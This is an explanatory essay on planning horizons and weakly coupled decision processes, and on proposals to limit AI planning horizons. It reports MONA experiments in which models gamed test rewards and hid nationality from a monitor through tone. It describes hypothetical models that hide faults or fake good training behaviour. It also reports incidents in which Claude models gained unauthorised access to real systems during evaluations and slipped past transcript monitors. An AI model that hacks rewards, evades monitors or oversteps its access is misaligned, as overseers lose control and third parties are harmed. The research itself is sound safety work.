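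In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2024) tightened this bound by counting only the states where the short and long horizons lead to different actions. They also added a term for errors in a learned model. In their experiments, shorter horizons were more useful when the agent couldn't observe the state fully. They trained 150 agents to balance a pole on a cart. The longest horizon was best with exact sensors, but a shorter one could do better with moderate noise. No agent learned the task with heavy noise.

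The horizon can also vary from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shortens it where the model's errors add up fastest, which made learning more efficient. This rule could hurt a planner that knows only its own block, because its model is likely to be worst near the exits, where looking further ahead may matter most.

### Sharing a budget

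Much of the literature uses "weakly coupled" differently, to describe processes linked only by limits on shared resources. *Asymptotically Optimal Policies for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Goldsztajn and Avrachenkov, 2026) studies many identical processes of this kind. For instance, a company may run a hundred projects with a fixed number of employees and trucks. Once it has assigned the employees and trucks, each project develops independently.

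The projects' states aren't linked to one another, so δ would be zero, yet whether a project gets a truck may depend entirely on the other projects. Goldsztajn and Avrachenkov's policies approach the best possible average reward per project as the number of projects grows, because the share of projects in each state becomes predictable. This guarantee depends on having many projects, not on weak links between them, so it doesn't justify ignoring the rest of the system when planning for one project.

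A common approach to such problems is to put a price on each resource and let every project plan separately. Chen and Peng note that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large in general. They have a better result for index policies, which give each project a priority score and serve the highest-scoring ones. With *N* projects, their bound on the error from adding up local values grows in proportion to √*N*. Going from 100 projects to 10,000 therefore raises the bound on the total error tenfold while cutting the bound on the error per project to a tenth.

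Soheili, Nadarajah and Yang (2026), in *Weakly Time-Coupled Approximation of Markov Decision Processes*, use a similar term for a property of an approximation. The stages need not be weakly linked in the problem itself. Their method estimates the value of each stage of a long problem with formulas that link only neighbouring stages, and it gives a guaranteed upper limit on what any policy can achieve. They developed it for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as abandoning a project. They say that frequent replanning tends to do poorly on these but often works well when a firm can undo its decisions, for example by selling stock it has built up.

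## What does limiting the planning horizon do in AI systems?

People who want to limit AI systems' planning horizons have mostly given reasons other than weak links between domains. Some think people can specify and check small tasks more reliably than large ones. Others expect long-range planning to bring less advantage than many fear, or hope a system will not learn elaborate schemes if its training never rewards them.

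### Bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, criticises picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent and proposes a large collection of AI services instead. According to the entry *AI Services (CAIS)* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a contract by noon is such a task, but making a company more profitable is not, because it has no natural end. In a passage quoted on the EA Forum, Drexler treats agents as one class of product among others, not as a "natural or necessary engine of progress".

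People set the bounds on a service when they define its task, so this definition does not depend on Simon and Ando's theorem. A bounded task can still have large effects elsewhere, for instance if a translation misstates a clause in a peace treaty.

One common objection is that customers often want a broad result, such as profit, more than a single task, such as a translation, which gives companies a reason to sell agents that keep working towards broad goals. Another is that people can connect services so that they act as a longer-running planner. If one service drafts a plan, a second carries out the first step and a third revises the plan, together they behave like a planner that replans at every step.

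### The case for short-term goals

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), accept that AI systems will outperform people in many fields, but doubt that they will take control from humanity. In their view, a takeover would require a system with long-term goals that is far more powerful than people helped by systems with only short-term goals.

In this argument, "short-term" is a broad category that includes winning at chess, designing a bridge and writing software to a specification, because someone can judge each result on its own merits. Running a country for a generation is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the country has tried it.

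Barak and Edelman argue mainly that the world is unpredictable. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones over a few days, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead. They expect the same in business and politics. If they are right, an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive, and a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers could compete with one that AI runs entirely.

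*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* cites cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests, where the average is about 5. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and doctors averaged 7.4, but the company heads earned three times as much. A reader of the forum version pointed out that companies choose their leaders for several qualities at once, which lowers the average score on each quality even if more of it would always help. The Swedish figures therefore don't show that extra skill is worthless to a chief executive, let alone that skill far beyond the human range would be.

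Barak and Edelman also expected systems with long horizons to be hard to train. If every step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.6 per cent of hundred-step attempts reach the reward at the end. This has been less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2022, and developers now often train language models on tasks with many steps.

The essay does not mention Simon or Ando, and their theorem would not have helped its main argument. In a forum reply, Vanessa Kosoy objected that some things, such as wealth and technology, accumulate for decades instead of getting lost in noise. Kosoy added that processes run at many speeds, and that the settled state of each fast process is an input to slower ones. A planner can therefore start with the slow processes and work back to the fast ones.

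Simon and Ando's second proposition is that, in the long run, blocks affect each other only through their aggregates. In a nearly decomposable world, a long-range planner needs only those aggregates, so planning far ahead is easier than the argument from chaos suggests. The reply to Kosoy was that simple rules already predict these slow-moving aggregates about as well as anything can, and that the rest is noise. Whether that is right depends on how much skill it takes to forecast the aggregates, which neither side measured.

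### Can short-term training produce long-term goals?

Barak and Edelman give the example of an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests, and that later writes the tests for its own future work. They see no reason to fear that it will write a faulty test and accept a low score now to collect high scores later, because training maximised the reward for each task separately. They make the same point about GPT-3, a language model that learned to predict one word or word fragment at a time. It doesn't repeat one word for ever, even though this could raise its total score on a long text, since each repetition is easy to predict after the first ten or so.

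They concede in a footnote that short training episodes might accidentally produce a system with long-term goals. Replies to the forum version describe two ways this could happen.

A company might judge an AI programmer by how its software performs in the first hour after release. The programmer may then learn to hide faults until the hour has passed. Months later, the company discovers some of these cases and trains against them. This training favours programmers that don't tamper with the evidence, but it equally favours those that tamper only in ways nobody will ever discover, which requires thinking well beyond the first hour. The company might notice the problem early, since imperfect cover-ups cost it money, but it would then have to resist the quick fix of penalising only the cases it found.

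In the second case, the system already has a long-term goal and performs well in training to keep training from changing that goal, so we can't infer its horizon from good scores. One respondent in the discussion called this speculative but plausible, and doubted that anyone could yet predict how often it would happen.

### Four things people call a horizon

These disputes involve several meanings of "horizon". An episode is the stretch of activity over which training adds up rewards. Carlsmith, who writes about AI systems that might scheme against their developers, distinguishes training a model on long episodes from using short episodes to train one that pursues goals over a much longer period.

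An AI programmer might be rewarded in training after each function it writes, with each reward covering just that function. The trained model's goal could still be the quality of each function or of the whole program, and one has to infer which from its behaviour. A company may then run the model for a week, far longer than a training episode, with notes that carry over from one day to the next.

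In the theory of controlled Markov chains, the planning horizon *H* corresponds to what the model pursues, which training influences but does not fully determine. The chance that the model eventually leaves its domain also depends on how long it runs, even if it optimizes only for its next reward.

The fourth meaning comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. For each AI system, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from that time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. This horizon measures ability rather than how far ahead a system plans. A task that takes a person ten hours might consist of 200 short translations, none of which requires planning beyond the next few minutes.

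Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figures as of October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, after METR corrected an earlier estimate of 14.5. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every 129 days since 2023, a sevenfold increase per year. METR had no estimates for several later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the 12-hour figure understates what the newest systems can do.

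The estimates for long tasks are rough. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks in the updated set take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), capping task length at eight hours would lower the 50 per cent horizons by 10 to 15 per cent. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

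None of these numbers can replace *H* in an error bound. A developer could use single-step rewards to train a model with a 12-hour METR horizon, and a thermostat controller with almost no METR horizon could minimise a heating bill over a whole winter.

### Training on one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) report the most direct experiments on limiting the span of reward. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject. They were concerned about multi-step hacks, because later steps can exploit what earlier ones set up and an overseer may not recognise the plan.

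Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards that follow an action and adjusts the system to increase the total. In MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", only the reward for the present step counts. An overseer supplies the foresight by judging how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. In state *sᵢ*, the system learns to choose the action

$$a_i=\arg\max_a\left[r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\right]$$

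where *r^I* is the immediate reward and *r^A* the overseer's approval. The approval does a similar job to an exit price, but it must not depend on what the action actually led to, only on what the overseer expects.

In the 2022 discussion, Edelman considered a similar agent whose reward depends on predicted rather than actual long-term consequences. He called it an interesting middle ground but thought it was closer to a long-term agent. A one-step planner with an exit price is also closer to a long-term agent.

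Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent acts, it has an incentive to control the present state, reward and approval, but nothing later. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to control every later state and reward. The proof does not require weak links, and in the experiments the first step strongly affects the second. The paper does not cite Simon and Ando.

The first experiment closely resembles Barak and Edelman's AI programmer. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned up to 1 point for tests that were correct and valid, and up to 1 for the share of tests its code passed. It earned nothing for how well the tests covered the problem. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They trained it ten times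 with each method, using the same rewards.

With ordinary training, in which the reward for the code also counted towards the choice of tests, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as a set that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. So Barak and Edelman were right about a system that learns each task separately, but a horizon of just two steps was enough to produce the behaviour they had called an unfounded worry.

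In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A second model monitored the rewritten text and penalised any mention of nationality.

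Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. In one case, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably but was much more doubtful about the same figures for an English applicant. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score hardly changed. Both models had average monitor penalties below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. Judging by the monitor, almost no information about nationality passed from the first step to the second, although it was enough to decide the loan.

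The third experiment allowed longer horizons in a simple grid world. An agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole, which earns a higher score if doing so takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with long optimisation horizons learned to block the camera, while one-step agents with accurate approval pushed in a single box and stopped. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents with very short horizons failed to solve the task, but agents with an intermediate horizon still solved it without blocking the camera.

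### When approval depends on results

In the loan task, MONA failed after Farquhar and colleagues made the seemingly sensible change of basing the approval on an actual loan decision by a frozen copy of the model, which no longer learned. The model in training learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. The researchers warn that using a prediction market for the approval could have the same effect, because traders might foresee that a summary with hidden information will score well.

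This qualifies the earlier case for an exit price that correctly reflects long-run losses. In the two-block example, the rewards were exactly what the designer cared about, so the best price was the one that best predicted them. If the rewards are flawed, as they were in the loan task, a price that predicts them perfectly also rewards the flaws. An overseer's judgment may then be safer, even if it predicts the rewards less accurately, as long as the overseer cares about the right things.

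MONA has other limits. It does not prevent single-step hacks, such as code that detects the known tests and returns the expected answers. The agent also has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a bad action is good. Each step therefore has to be small enough for an overseer to judge, and smaller than any single action that could do serious damage. The method also rules out good plans that no overseer understands. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant.

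The MONA paper did not recommend the method for the AI systems of 2025, whose reward hacks people could usually find and correct. Its language model experiments used two-step tasks, so they compare a horizon of two steps with a horizon of one. Only the grid world experiment had longer horizons, and a small grid is very different from the setting of an agent that works for a day.

Of the three claims behind a confined planner, MONA supports the one about incentives. Training gives the agent no reason to set up later gains, but its actions may still affect people outside its domain. The overseer has to notice those effects and account for them in its approval. Farquhar and colleagues also note that the agent may have motives from other parts of its training, which MONA doesn't remove.

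### Horizons that lengthen again

Limiting how far ahead a learning algorithm is rewarded may not be enough if people choose between algorithms by their longer-term results. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study learners that change their own future inputs. Their example is a recommendation system meant to predict what users will click. It can become more accurate by learning what users like, as intended, or by changing users so that they are easier to predict.

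Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. They worry that changing the algorithm or the training process can reveal the incentive. They found that meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts the learner according to its results, can do this.

Suppose two versions of a recommendation system each learn only from the next click. Version A predicts 70 per cent of clicks correctly every day. Version B starts at 69 per cent, but it happens to narrow its readers' tastes, which raises its accuracy to 80 per cent after a month. A company that compares the versions on the first day will keep A, but if it compares monthly averages it will keep B. Although neither version looks ahead, choosing B selects for a month of influence on readers. The effective training horizon is therefore as long as the longest period over which anyone compares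 results and discards the worse performers.

People can also deliberately build long-range foresight from short-horizon parts. *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal by Arun from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a model that optimises only for scores it receives soon after answering. Asked in August about a November election, such a model may produce reasoning that immediately impresses its graders instead of an accurate forecast. Arun suggests asking it in August what it will predict in September about its own October forecast. In September the developers ask what it will predict in October and use its reply to score the August answer. In October they ask who will win. Only the October forecast has to wait for the election result.

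If the model expects each later answer to be as accurate as possible, its best strategy at every stage is to forecast the election honestly. This resembles temporal difference learning, a standard method in which a system adjusts today's estimate of future reward towards tomorrow's. Arun reports no experiment. A consistent bias could build up along the chain, so that two percentage points at each of three stages might add up to six, although training would penalise the errors.

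The proposal depends on the forecasts having little effect on the outcome, much as confining a planner depends on the planner having little effect outside its domain. Arun imagines several AI companies asking whether their competitors will keep to cautious schedules. The system predicts that they won't, so each company speeds up, and the forecast comes true because the companies believed it.

### A boundary that did not exist

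Confining a planner to one domain depends on someone knowing where that domain ends. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident that September. In each test, a model had to find secret information on a machine in a fictional scenario. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

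Anthropic and the partner that built the tests had in effect assumed that the probability of leaving the test environment was zero. But the coupling δ depends on what a planner can do under any available policy, and the connection remained despite the instructions and the designers' beliefs.

The incidents also show how inaccurate estimates of δ from past records can be. Anthropic found the first three incidents, involving six runs, in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of roughly one run in 24,000. It later recreated the conditions in a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. In that exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30 per cent of the time.

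These rates are per run, not per step, and the records cover several models, so neither rate estimates δ. Anthropic is also cautious about applying results from a simulation to the real world. Still, an average over many ordinary runs is a poor guide to what happens in the rare state where the model has strong reason to leave. The first scan also missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, including the fourth incident, so the list of places to look for exits was incomplete.

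Asking the planner where its boundary lies would not have solved the problem. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the task, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Anthropic had initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because it believed the models' statements about being in a simulation.

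The models misjudged the boundary in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model first decided that it was on a copy of the entire internet and stopped when it realised its mistake, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the situation. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

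Monitors that read the models' reasoning had a related weakness. Anthropic tested new monitors that check transcripts after the fact, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block harmful actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

Anthropic found no sign that the models in these incidents had goals beyond the assigned exercise, so they did not need long-term ambitions to leave their domain. A planner with a horizon of ten steps would also leave if the reward lay nine steps away, outside its domain. The incidents do not test limited horizons, because all of them involved agents that worked for many hours on one task. They also do not contradict Simon and Ando's theorem, which assumes weak links, because the open internet connection gave these agents a strong link. Anthropic believes that cutting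 the tests off from the internet, as intended, would have prevented the incidents. That measure does not depend on the planner's horizon.
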